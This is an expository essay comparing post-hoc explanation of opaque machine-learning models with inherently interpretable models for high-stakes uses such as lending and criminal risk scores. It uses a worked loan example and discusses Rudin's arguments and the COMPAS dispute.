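# Whether explaining opaque models can be reconciled with building interpretable ones for high-stakes use

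## Explaining a decision, reading the internals, building a readable model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and interpretable machine learning are overlapping fields that study how people can understand the predictions of machine-learning models. Such a model is a function that an algorithm fits to recorded cases and people then apply to new ones. Hospitals, courts and lenders rely on these models, and often nobody who uses them can follow the calculation from input to output.

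Some researchers try to explain an existing model's decisions or study its internals. Others argue that people should use readable models from the start when the stakes are high. Cynthia Rudin (2018) made this second argument most bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One of her reasons was that an explanation made afterwards can misdescribe the model.

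In Rudin's paper, a "black box" is a function that is too complicated for any person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, is secret, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. A large neural network is too complicated to follow even when every number in it is public.

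The running example is a bank's loan decisions. The bank has records of past loans, each listing the input variables (the quantities that go into the model, such as income or debts) and whether the borrower repaid. A new applicant owes 45% of her annual income, has made two late payments in the past year and opened her first credit account five years ago. The bank runs her record through a neural network with hundreds of input variables. The network gives her a 38% probability of repayment, which is below the 50% cut-off, so the bank refuses her. (The figures are fictitious.) She may ask why she was refused, a regulator may ask how the network works in general, and someone at the bank may ask whether it needed a neural network.

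*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, and most later writers still use this distinction. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanation covers what further information people can draw from a model after training and may not reveal how it works.

### Explaining one decision

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the standard procedures, LIME. It builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original's predictions. LIME generates thousands of variants of the applicant's record, runs the bank's network on each, gives most weight to the variants closest to her real record, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The formula describes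 the network only near her record. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the network f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the applicant x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The applicant would receive a short list: late payments count heavily against her, debts count against her, and five years of credit count slightly in her favour.

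Feature attribution gives each input variable a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's values one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected output. Since the order can matter, it averages over all orders. For a linear model with independent input variables, a variable's contribution equals its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. If each late payment has a weight of −0.5 and the average applicant has 0.4 of them, her two late payments contribute −0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = −0.8. Her debts contribute −0.6 and her short credit history −0.2, so the three contributions together lower the average score of 1.1 to her score of −0.5. An exact calculation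 takes too much computation for a large network, so practitioners approximate, often by assuming that the input variables are independent. That assumption is doubtful in loan data, where heavy debts and late payments tend to go together.

Saliency maps come from image recognition. Suppose the bank also feeds scanned payslips to its network. A common method computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Lipton warns that such a map is very local, and that changing a single pixel can produce a quite different map.

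A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, present it as a search for the nearest altered input with the desired output. In Rudin's lending example, the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The applicant learns one thing to change, but very little about how the network weighs everything else.

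### Reading the internals

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and the numbers these units produce are its activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts to find out what they represent and how they produce the output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish it, as the study of how a network solves a whole class of problems, from attribution methods, which try to explain why the network made one particular decision. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

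Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of reading a network's internals into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Single neurons are a poor choice of part because researchers keep finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for learned features, which are directions or units inside a network that respond to some recurring property of the input. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of learned features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activations closely while using only a few features at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "irregular income". The label is a human guess, and SAEs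 have other limits too.

A probe works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with a concept, such as whether the applicant is self-employed, and trains a small classifier to recover it from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that carries out one identifiable task. In the bank's network, a handful of neurons might take in raw debts and raw income and compute the ratio between them. To check such a claim, researchers change the part and watch the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the usual tests, in which researchers set the part's output to zero or replace it with its average over the dataset,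 then measure how much performance drops. In one study they review, Michel and colleagues tried this on each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT (an attention head is a component that passes information between words) and found that most contributed little. A small drop does not prove that a part does nothing, though, because if two parts do the same job, removing either one alone will barely lower performance.

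Such work can uncover methods quite unlike the ones people use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would do the sum with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose signals into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

Mechanistic interpretability falls partly into each of Lipton's two categories. It begins after training, like a post-hoc explanation, but its aim is to learn how the model works, which he classes as transparency. Lipton says that the division is not absolute.

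### Building a readable model

A model is interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that the people who need to understand it can follow its own computation. The right constraints depend on the field. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) list several, including sparsity (few terms), an output that can only rise as a given variable rises, and agreement with physical laws. They think trying to list them all would be futile.

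The plainest form is the rule list. An algorithm tries the rules in order, and the first one that fits decides the case. For the bank it might look like this:

- IF late payments ≥ 2 AND debt > 40% of income, THEN predict default
- ELSE IF first account < 1 year old AND debt > 30% of income, THEN predict default
- ELSE predict repayment

The applicant is refused solely because she meets the first condition. An algorithm can learn such a list from data, even though it may look like a loan officer's rule of thumb. Rudin describes the search as minimising the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

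Point-score systems add up small whole numbers. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea: 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for at least 40, and minus 6 for women. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 scores 2, which a doctor can work out without a computer.

An additive model is more flexible. It has the form F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), with a separate function for each input variable, and each function can take any shape that people can plot. A small one for the bank, with f₀ = 1.5, could have these values:

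| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: debt as a share of income | under 20%: +0.6 | 20–40%: 0 | over 40%: −0.9 |
| f₂: late payments in the past year | none: +0.5 | one: −0.4 | two or more: −1.2 |
| f₃: years since first account | under 2: −0.5 | 2–10: +0.1 | over 10: +0.4 |

For the applicant, F = 1.5 − 0.9 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.5, which the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^−F) converts to a 38% probability of repayment. Had she owed between 20% and 40% of her income, F would have been 0.4 and the probability 60%. She can read this counterfactual from the table. According to Lipton, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, fits its credit models with a related method, logistic regression, and gives interpretability as a reason.

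Images and free text need other designs, because a single pixel or word means little on its own. A prototype model compares a new case with stored examples and adds up the similarities. Rudin's example is a network that classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those parts in training photographs. The bank's version would compare the applicant with a few typical past borrowers. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts, then bases its prediction only on those estimates. The bank's network might estimate "steady income" and "overstretched". A loan officer who finds one of the estimates wrong can correct it and recompute the prediction. However, how the network derives the estimates from the raw documents may remain as opaque as before.

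Lipton splits transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input variable, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably always arrives at the same solution. The bank's additive model is simulatable and decomposable, but with 400 terms instead of three it would no longer be simulatable. Lipton therefore doesn't consider linear models or decision trees inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

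The bank may also be able to choose among many models that are about equally accurate. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. If this set is large, some of the models in it may be easy to read.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, accuracy

The additive model and the network both put the applicant at 38%. Suppose they also agree on nearly everyone else, but the network relies heavily on postcodes, which correlate with debts and late payments in the bank's records. The table above shows exactly how the bank decides if it lends by the additive model. But if it lends by the network and offers the table as an explanation, that explanation is false, even though the table almost always predicts the network's output correctly.

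Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, rather than how plausible it sounds. Fidelity, the agreement between a surrogate's predictions and the model's, is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that fidelity tests faithfulness only if we assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The postcode case is a counterexample to that assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out.

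Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), it does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Human approval is therefore no test of faithfulness, and neither is usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanation highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the classifier made its predictions. That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding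 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem.

Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match the world, and it has no fixed connection with either of the other two. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them from the atheism group. The model was accurate on its test data for a reason that would fail elsewhere, and only a reasonably faithful explanation could reveal that.

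### High stakes, and two contested words

Rudin's high-stakes decisions are those that deeply affect human lives, and Tull and colleagues give bail, loans and hiring as examples. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a comparable test, covering solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability in advertising, or where a person can check the output afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A decision is high-stakes, then, when an error can do a person serious harm and nobody is likely to catch it in time, as with the refused loan.

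Researchers disagree on what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean. Rudin and colleagues distinguish sharply between the two, while Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, attributes such differences more to the intuitions of separate disciplines than to any shared theory. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) tended to distinguish the terms. Ten of the 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals, and participants generally saw explainability as the broader term.

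From here on, "interpretable" describes only a model whose form lets people read it, and "explanation" means a post-hoc explanation unless qualified. Mechanistic interpretability keeps its established name, though most of the networks it studies are not interpretable in this sense.

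## What it would mean for the two programmes to compete or to complement each other

The bank could keep its neural network and attach explanations to it, or it could use the additive table to make lending decisions. People who argue over that choice are often arguing about different things. Some deny that the explanations are true. Others would prefer the table even if the explanations were true. Still others worry less about this bank than about researchers and regulators, who may stop asking for readable models once explanations are available. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may not settle the others.

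### Conflict over truth

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. The "intrinsic" (interpretable-by-design) camp believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The other camp believes that black boxes (here, models too complicated to follow) can be explained too, though it may be very hard. Rudin belongs to the intrinsic camp, arguing that a completely faithful explanation would just reproduce the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the related objection that a post-hoc procedure approximates a system's outputs and has no formal connection to how the system reasons.

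The intrinsic camp's claim is easier to refute than to confirm. Researchers could plant a known method in an ordinary network and see whether an explanation procedure recovers it. If one procedure did so reliably, on networks its designers had never seen, the claim would be false. Failures would prove much less, because a better procedure might still be found. Madsen and colleagues describe a long cycle in which researchers propose post-hoc procedures and others debunk them, but they grant that nobody can prove a good one will never appear. They add that without guarantees nobody could recognise a good one. That seems too pessimistic, since planted methods offer at least a partial test. The test is partial because a network with a planted method may be easier to explain than one that learned its own.

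### Conflict over deployment

Only one model can decide the applicant's case. Rudin considers a rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She thinks such models are common. In a keynote reported by INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research and analytics, she argued that many real problems have many equally good models, so accuracy does not require complexity. Comparing both kinds of model on the bank's own records would settle whether an interpretable one performs equally well there.

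This dispute can continue even after the one over whether explanations are true is settled. The COMPAS rearrest score needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of these entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not remove these errors, whereas a model with three inputs would avoid most of them.

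Rudin's rule also offers no interpretable alternative for tasks that really need a large language model. In an interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she said that nobody knows how to make these models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. The choice for such tasks is therefore between using a black box and using no model.

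### Conflict over effort and permission

Rudin argues that belief in an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has led many researchers not to attempt an interpretable model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. The organisers did not ask for an interpretable model because they had not expected one to be possible. Rudin and her co-workers submitted an additive model anyway and won one of the prizes, and she reports that interpretable and explained models performed equally well on those data. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) still finds a prevailing preference for post-hoc explanation and attributes it to the same assumed trade-off.

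One complaint is that an explanation can make an unnecessary black box look acceptable. Rudin reads European data-protection law as requiring only an explanation, without making clear whether it must be faithful to the model. If so, a company could comply by giving a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how its model works.

Madsen and colleagues suggest a different cause for the neglect of interpretable models. Companies like off-the-shelf models and think about interpretability later, and most lack the staff to design an interpretable model of their own. If so, taking explanation methods away would leave the bank with the same network and no explanation of it. COMPAS also doesn't fit well with the idea that explanation methods give companies permission to use opaque models. Rudin blames profit there, and post-hoc explanation plays no part in it. A company can sell a secret score,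 but it can hardly charge for a public list of three rules that is about as accurate.

Rudin's milder policy proposal would produce some of the missing evidence. It would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. If many organisations found a good interpretable model as soon as they looked, it would mean that they had lacked one because they had not tried to find one. Showing that explanation methods caused this failure to try would also require comparing fields that adopted those methods early with fields that adopted them late.

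### Dividing the work

The simplest way to reconcile the two programmes is to use them for different tasks. Madsen and colleagues suggest interpretable models for critical applications and post-hoc explanation where somebody can verify the result, as in drug discovery. There, a feature attribution method identifies the stretch of a genetic sequence that seems responsible for producing a protein, and a laboratory experiment tests whether it is. If the explanation is false, the result is a wasted experiment. A refused applicant has no such way to test an explanation. Yet Madsen and colleagues also report that lenders and insurers already use post-hoc explanation to assess loans and risks, so current practice does not follow this division.

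Other authors draw the line elsewhere:

- Rudin divides by stakes, and by whether a person can correct the output.
- Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for language-processing networks, divide by time. People can examine an interpretable model before anyone is harmed, while post-hoc methods also serve courts and bank auditors, who arrive after somebody has built the model.
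- Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, divide by audience. Mechanistic interpretability mainly serves researchers and developers rather than end users, and even among researchers one way of breaking up a network may suit the control of its outputs and another the detection of deception.
- *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) divides by role. A model that is neither interpretable nor explainable is often better as a tool or assistant to science than as a scientific model.

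The division holds only if each approach is good enough at its job. In drug discovery, that means showing that experiments guided by explanations find more real effects than experiments chosen without them. The division breaks down if a high-stakes job turns out to need a black box. Rudin wrote that she had never found one that did in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance. Given what she says about language models, triage from free-text referral letters could be one, but only if simpler ways of reading the letters did clearly worse.

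### Studying the opaque model, deploying a readable one

The two programmes could also work in sequence, and Rudin concedes part of this. She writes that uninterpretable algorithms can help with high-stakes decisions as part of the process of discovering knowledge, for instance by showing what accuracy to expect, but that they are generally not the final goal of that process. The bank could train its network, see that it predicts 80% of repayments correctly, and then improve the table until it is nearly as accurate.

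That is a narrow concession, because the network supplies a target and nobody has to look inside it. Rudin goes slightly further in a remark about a network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which described the equipment rather than the patient. She says an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the problem. But she doubts that black boxes can find hidden patterns that interpretable models can't. If a pattern is strong enough to improve a network's predictions, a flexible interpretable model might find it too.

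Her own experience supports this. She told AIhub that she first tried a black box to find weaknesses in New York's power grid, but that it recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to simple models, which the engineers could criticise. Their criticism helped the team correct both the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than any of the black boxes had been.

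Sharkey and colleagues expect to learn much more from a network's internals. They reason that if an AI system outperforms every tool people have designed for a scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. They give protein folding as an example and list extracting such knowledge among the aims of mechanistic interpretability. They also think that learning how to decompose trained networks may suggest how to train networks that are easy to decompose. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) likewise say in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that post-hoc findings can guide the choice of concepts and modules for interpretable designs.

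The sequence largely avoids the dispute over whether explanations are true. Suppose analysts study the bank's network and come to believe that late payments matter less when an applicant's income is irregular. They add a term for this to the table and test it on fresh records. If predictions improve, the term was worth adding, even if the analysts misread the network. An explanation used this way has to be a good source of hypotheses, and its faithfulness matters only as far as it improves them.

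A fair test needs a control group, though. One team would build a readable model using what it found in the network, while another would spend the same time and money building one from the raw data alone. With 400 input variables, a computer can search all 79,800 pairs for useful combinations without help from a network, but there are about 10.6 million triples. The network is therefore more likely to help with complex patterns than with simple ones, but complex patterns are also harder to fit into a model that people can read. If the team without the network did equally well every time, studying the network was unnecessary.

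### Merging the two

The programmes would merge if people could train a capable network whose own internals served as the explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs try this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They largely agree with Rudin about whether explanations are true, writing that the usual tools explain a model that nobody trained to make the explanation valid. They trained a language model of 8 billion parameters with a layer of concepts between the main network and the output. Sharkey and colleagues are also interested in training for interpretability, but report that many earlier attempts performed worse than ordinary networks and still packed several features into the same units.

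To succeed, a merged model must be nearly as accurate as an opaque network with similar training. When outsiders change a labelled part, the output must also change as they would expect from the label. Even an accurate merged model can fail if its output depends mostly on unlabelled parts.

Madsen and colleagues had already argued in general terms in 2024 for approaches that are neither purely post-hoc nor purely intrinsic. They think both camps have a poor record, because post-hoc methods keep failing tests of faithfulness and many designs presented as interpretable are only partly so. They propose keeping the general form of an ordinary network but training it so that explanations of it are faithful. They give three examples of how to do this, to show that new directions are possible.

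One is to train the model to fit an explanation method. Early versions trained two networks together, one to select the important inputs and the other to predict from that selection alone. But the selecting network can work out the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for example by always selecting the postcode when it predicts a default. The selection then does little to explain why the applicant is a risk. Later versions train the two networks separately, or use a fixed algorithm to remove unneeded inputs, but the explanations may still fail on cases unlike the training data.

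Another is to train the model so that developers can measure an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the inputs it ranks highest. In an ordinary network, a large change in the prediction after such a deletion is hard to interpret, because the network was not trained on records with gaps and the change may be due to the gap itself. So the developers train it on records with random gaps. If they then blank out the applicant's late payments and the prediction jumps, they have much better reason to think that the late payments mattered. They can even search for the explanation that scores best on this test, although the search is difficult. Guide Labs' language model uses the same idea. It is trained to fill in masked words, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data.

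In the remaining approach, the model generates explanations of its own outputs, as chatbots do when asked. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous. People train the model on examples of what a good explanation looks like, but they don't know how the model works, so the training rewards explanations that people find convincing. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

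### Where the boundary runs

This all assumes that people can tell a post-hoc explanation from an interpretable model. The physics paper distinguishes them by timing. Post-hoc methods analyse an existing model, while intrinsic methods build structure into the model. Gao and colleagues instead call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. The two criteria usually agree. LIME's linear formula, for instance, is post-hoc by both, because it is fitted after training and the bank could rewrite it without changing any loan decision.

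The timing and path criteria give different classifications for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that is left in the network permanently. Let a be the activations at some layer. The SAE approximates them as â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with error e = a − â, where dᵢ is the direction of a learned feature, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Researchers normally run the SAE beside the network, whose later layers still use a, so Gao and colleagues class SAEs as post-hoc. But if engineers feed â to the later layers instead, every prediction depends on the learned features. By the path criterion, the SAE is then part of an intrinsic design, even though it was added after the network was trained.

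The swap turns the error e from a flaw in the explanation into a change to the model, which may become less accurate. Engineers could restore the accuracy by adding e back in, but then unexplained information would again bypass the features. An existing method close to the permanent SAE, "codebook features", replaces a network's activations with combinations of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Gao and colleagues count it as intrinsic, and Sharkey and colleagues cite it as an example of fine-tuning (further training of a finished network) for interpretability. So far its developers have tried it only on fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks.

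This case also shows that the criterion needs more than being on the path that computes the output. Every neuron in an ordinary network is on that path, and so is every circuit that researchers find there, yet Gao and colleagues class the study of such parts as post-hoc. People must also be able to read the part, and the design must force the computation to go through readable parts.

Models with named concepts differ in how much of their computation goes through those concepts. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its opaque network with a concept bottleneck. In the strict version, the loan decision depends only on the named concepts, and the model is intrinsic by either criterion from that layer onwards. Many designers add a side channel because the concepts leave out useful information. The score might then be 0.8 × steady income − 1.1 × overstretched + r, where r comes from unlabelled activations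 and a positive total means approval. For an applicant who scores 0.5 on steady income and 0.9 on overstretched, the concepts contribute −0.59. If r always stays between −0.1 and 0.1, she is refused whatever its value. If r can reach 2, the concepts may have almost no influence on the decision. Changing a concept changes the score in both versions, so both pass the test. Gao and colleagues accept such hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity for better performance. It would be more informative to report how much of the output passes through the concepts, as Guide Labs does among its measurements.

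Like the strict bottleneck, Rudin's example of an interpretable image model is readable only in its last steps. Her colleagues built the bird classifier by adding a prototype layer to the end of an existing type of opaque network. The model does use the final sum of similarities to reach its answer, but the layers that compute how similar two throats are remain as hard to read as before. Madsen and colleagues describe how the same problem misled researchers about attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted sum over a text. Researchers took the weights to show which words mattered. But in early models, the mechanism weighted the output of a black-box network that had already mixed the words together, so a large weight on one position could reflect a word elsewhere.

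An additive model raises the opposite difficulty, because people may never look at its parts even though none of them are hidden. The explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, builds each curve by adding up many small corrections, which nobody reads. People look at a plot of the finished curve instead. Unlike a surrogate model, the plot shows the very function that the model uses, though it may seem to be an explanation produced after training. Someone with the plots can read off the values for an applicant, add them up and get the model's score, up to the precision of the drawing. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations lossless, which is right as long as the plots cover every term, including any that combine two variables.

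Additive models are also useful for work on explaining opaque models, because they provide cases where the right explanation is known. Madsen and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that people can run post-hoc methods on interpretable models, and that agreement between the two counts in favour of both. Agreement proves little when each might be wrong, but for a linear model with independent variables, people can calculate the correct SHAP scores by hand, such as the −0.8 for the applicant's late payments. If a program returns a different score, the program or its approximations are at fault.

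## Whether an explanation of a black box can be true to it

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, and she means every explanation of a model too complicated to follow, including the good ones. Her argument is a dilemma:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that imitates it.
2. If the explanation and the black box differ, the explanation is wrong about some inputs.
3. If they match completely, the explanation can do the black box's job, and nobody needs the black box any more.
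4. So as long as people need a black box, every explanation of it is wrong somewhere.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's network on 90% of applicants. It is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the network either.

She also argues that a surrogate can predict a model's decisions almost perfectly while using quite different input variables, so better imitation would not remove her worry.

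### The right predictions for the wrong reason

Suppose the bank's network, despite its size, refuses anyone with two or more late payments and uses no other information. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a surrogate to six past decisions. In those records, everyone with two or more late payments happens to live in the north of the city, so the surrogate ends up with the rule "refuse people from the north".

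| Record | Late payments | Lives in | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | south | approve | approve |
| B | 1 | south | approve | approve |
| C | 0 | south | approve | approve |
| D | 2 | north | refuse | refuse |
| E | 3 | north | refuse | refuse |
| F | 2 | north | refuse | refuse |
| D, altered | 2 | south | refuse | approve |
| A, altered | 0 | north | approve | refuse |

The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the six real records. But if the bank used it to explain its decision to applicant D, it would falsely tell him that it had refused him because of where he lives. In the last two rows, the analyst changes one entry in a record and runs both models again. Their outputs differ, which reveals the mistake. More real records would not have revealed it if late payments and northern addresses always went together.

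Rudin's own example concerns models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in all the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate could match such a model's predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. She suggests that researchers call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

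### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin thinks that the American news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, the secret rearrest score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression used a person's race, age, sex, prior crimes, current charge and whether they were rearrested within two years to predict whether COMPAS had rated them medium or high risk rather than low. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^0.477, or about 1.61. For the regression's baseline case, a white man between 25 and 45 with no prior crimes, a felony charge and no later arrest, the probability of a higher rating is about 18%. For a black man who is otherwise the same, it is about 26%. ProPublica's "45 percent more likely"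 comes from comparing these two probabilities.

Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of the score in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). The company's documentation describes it as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, his age at first arrest and several subscales, and only the two ages can lower it. A person with no earlier arrests and nothing on the subscales should therefore have the lowest possible score for his age. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data the line bends, with the lowest general score dropping by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year up to 50, and 0.021 per year after that.

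They then subtracted this age curve from the scores and checked whether race helped predict what remained. It helped very little. Adding race to their most accurate method reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction also explains a black box from the outside, and they say that only the designers can verify it. They had no data on 22 questionnaire items about education, work and drug use. They also complain that ProPublica treated age as linear, but ProPublica's published regression table sorts defendants into three age bands. A weaker form of the complaint holds, because in the reconstruction the score for violent crime drops by about 0.2 a year until nearly age 22 and much more slowly afterwards. A single band for everybody under 25 therefore mixes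 people whose scores differ a good deal. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

ProPublica saw its regression differently, telling Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, that it had looked for a relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar defendants. It never claimed that COMPAS takes race as an input, and it reported that race is not among the 137 questions. Its best-known finding doesn't need the regression. By ProPublica's count, COMPAS had rated as higher risk 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested (23%). These figures measure how often the score was wrong and don't depend on how COMPAS calculated it. Northpointe replied that the score predicted equally well for both groups. Rudin and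 colleagues object that raw error rates ignore age and criminal history, and that a model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure.

Rudin is right that the regression cannot reveal what COMPAS computes, and her word "trend" describes it well. But most of ProPublica's claims were about who received which scores, and a trend is enough to support those. ProPublica overreached in its main article by saying that its test had "isolated the effect of race". Many readers probably took this to mean that the score used race or a proxy for it.

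### True but incomplete

The dilemma depends heavily on its definition of an explanation. A surrogate makes a prediction for every applicant, so it is wrong about the network wherever their predictions differ. Other explanations can differ from a model only by leaving things out. "The network refuses everyone with two or more late payments" is true of the network in the table, and would still be true if the network had a dozen further rules. In their survey of explanation methods, Madsen and colleagues cite Tim Miller's review of social-science research, in which he argues that good explanations pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, a standard by which incompleteness is normal.

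Rudin answers that a true explanation may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Even if both correctly show which part of the picture the network uses, nobody learns what it does with that part. An incomplete explanation therefore has to be true and also answer the question somebody asked. "Your late payments counted against you" may be true, but a loan applicant can't learn from it whether paying off a debt would help.

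### When the match is complete

Two programs can compute the same function even if people can read only one of them. Software companies rely on this when they sell compiled code and keep the source private. The bank's network might follow a short rule list for every possible applicant, with the list hidden in a million weights. Even then, the weights would be no easier to read, and somebody would first have to find the list, so Rudin isn't quite right that the original model would be interpretable. But she is right that the bank should then use the list and retire the network. On this reading, the dilemma is also a reason to look for such lists.

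A court that examines last year's refusals would still need an explanation of the retired network, though.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues (2024) and Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is usually NP-hard or worse. Roughly, this means that no known procedure solves every case in a reasonable time. The proofs concern the hardest cases, so a particular network may still have a short, exact equivalent that someone can find.

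Two programs can also agree on every output but compute it differently. One can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. This difference hardly matters to the applicant, because if a rule list agrees with the network on every possible record, she can use it to find out what the network would have decided had her record been different. It matters more to an engineer who wants to repair or retrain the network, because two programs that agree now may respond differently to the same change.

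The surrogate in the table falls well short of this standard, since it agrees with the network only on records the analyst had. Rudin's example of race has the same weakness. If a model ignores race, changing only the race entry in a record doesn't change the model's output, so this test exposes a surrogate that relies on race. People can therefore catch much of what she calls unfaithfulness by testing outputs, provided they can run the model on altered records, which outsiders could not do with COMPAS.

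### What 90% agreement means

Rudin's figure is too pessimistic in that the bank can easily spot the failures she worries about. It can run the surrogate and the network on the same 1,000 applicants, find the 100 on whom they differ, and withhold those explanations. But the figure is also too optimistic, because the other 900 explanations may be wrong too, as all six in the table were. A matching prediction is little evidence that the explanation gives the network's real reason, so the 90% doesn't estimate how many explanations are true.

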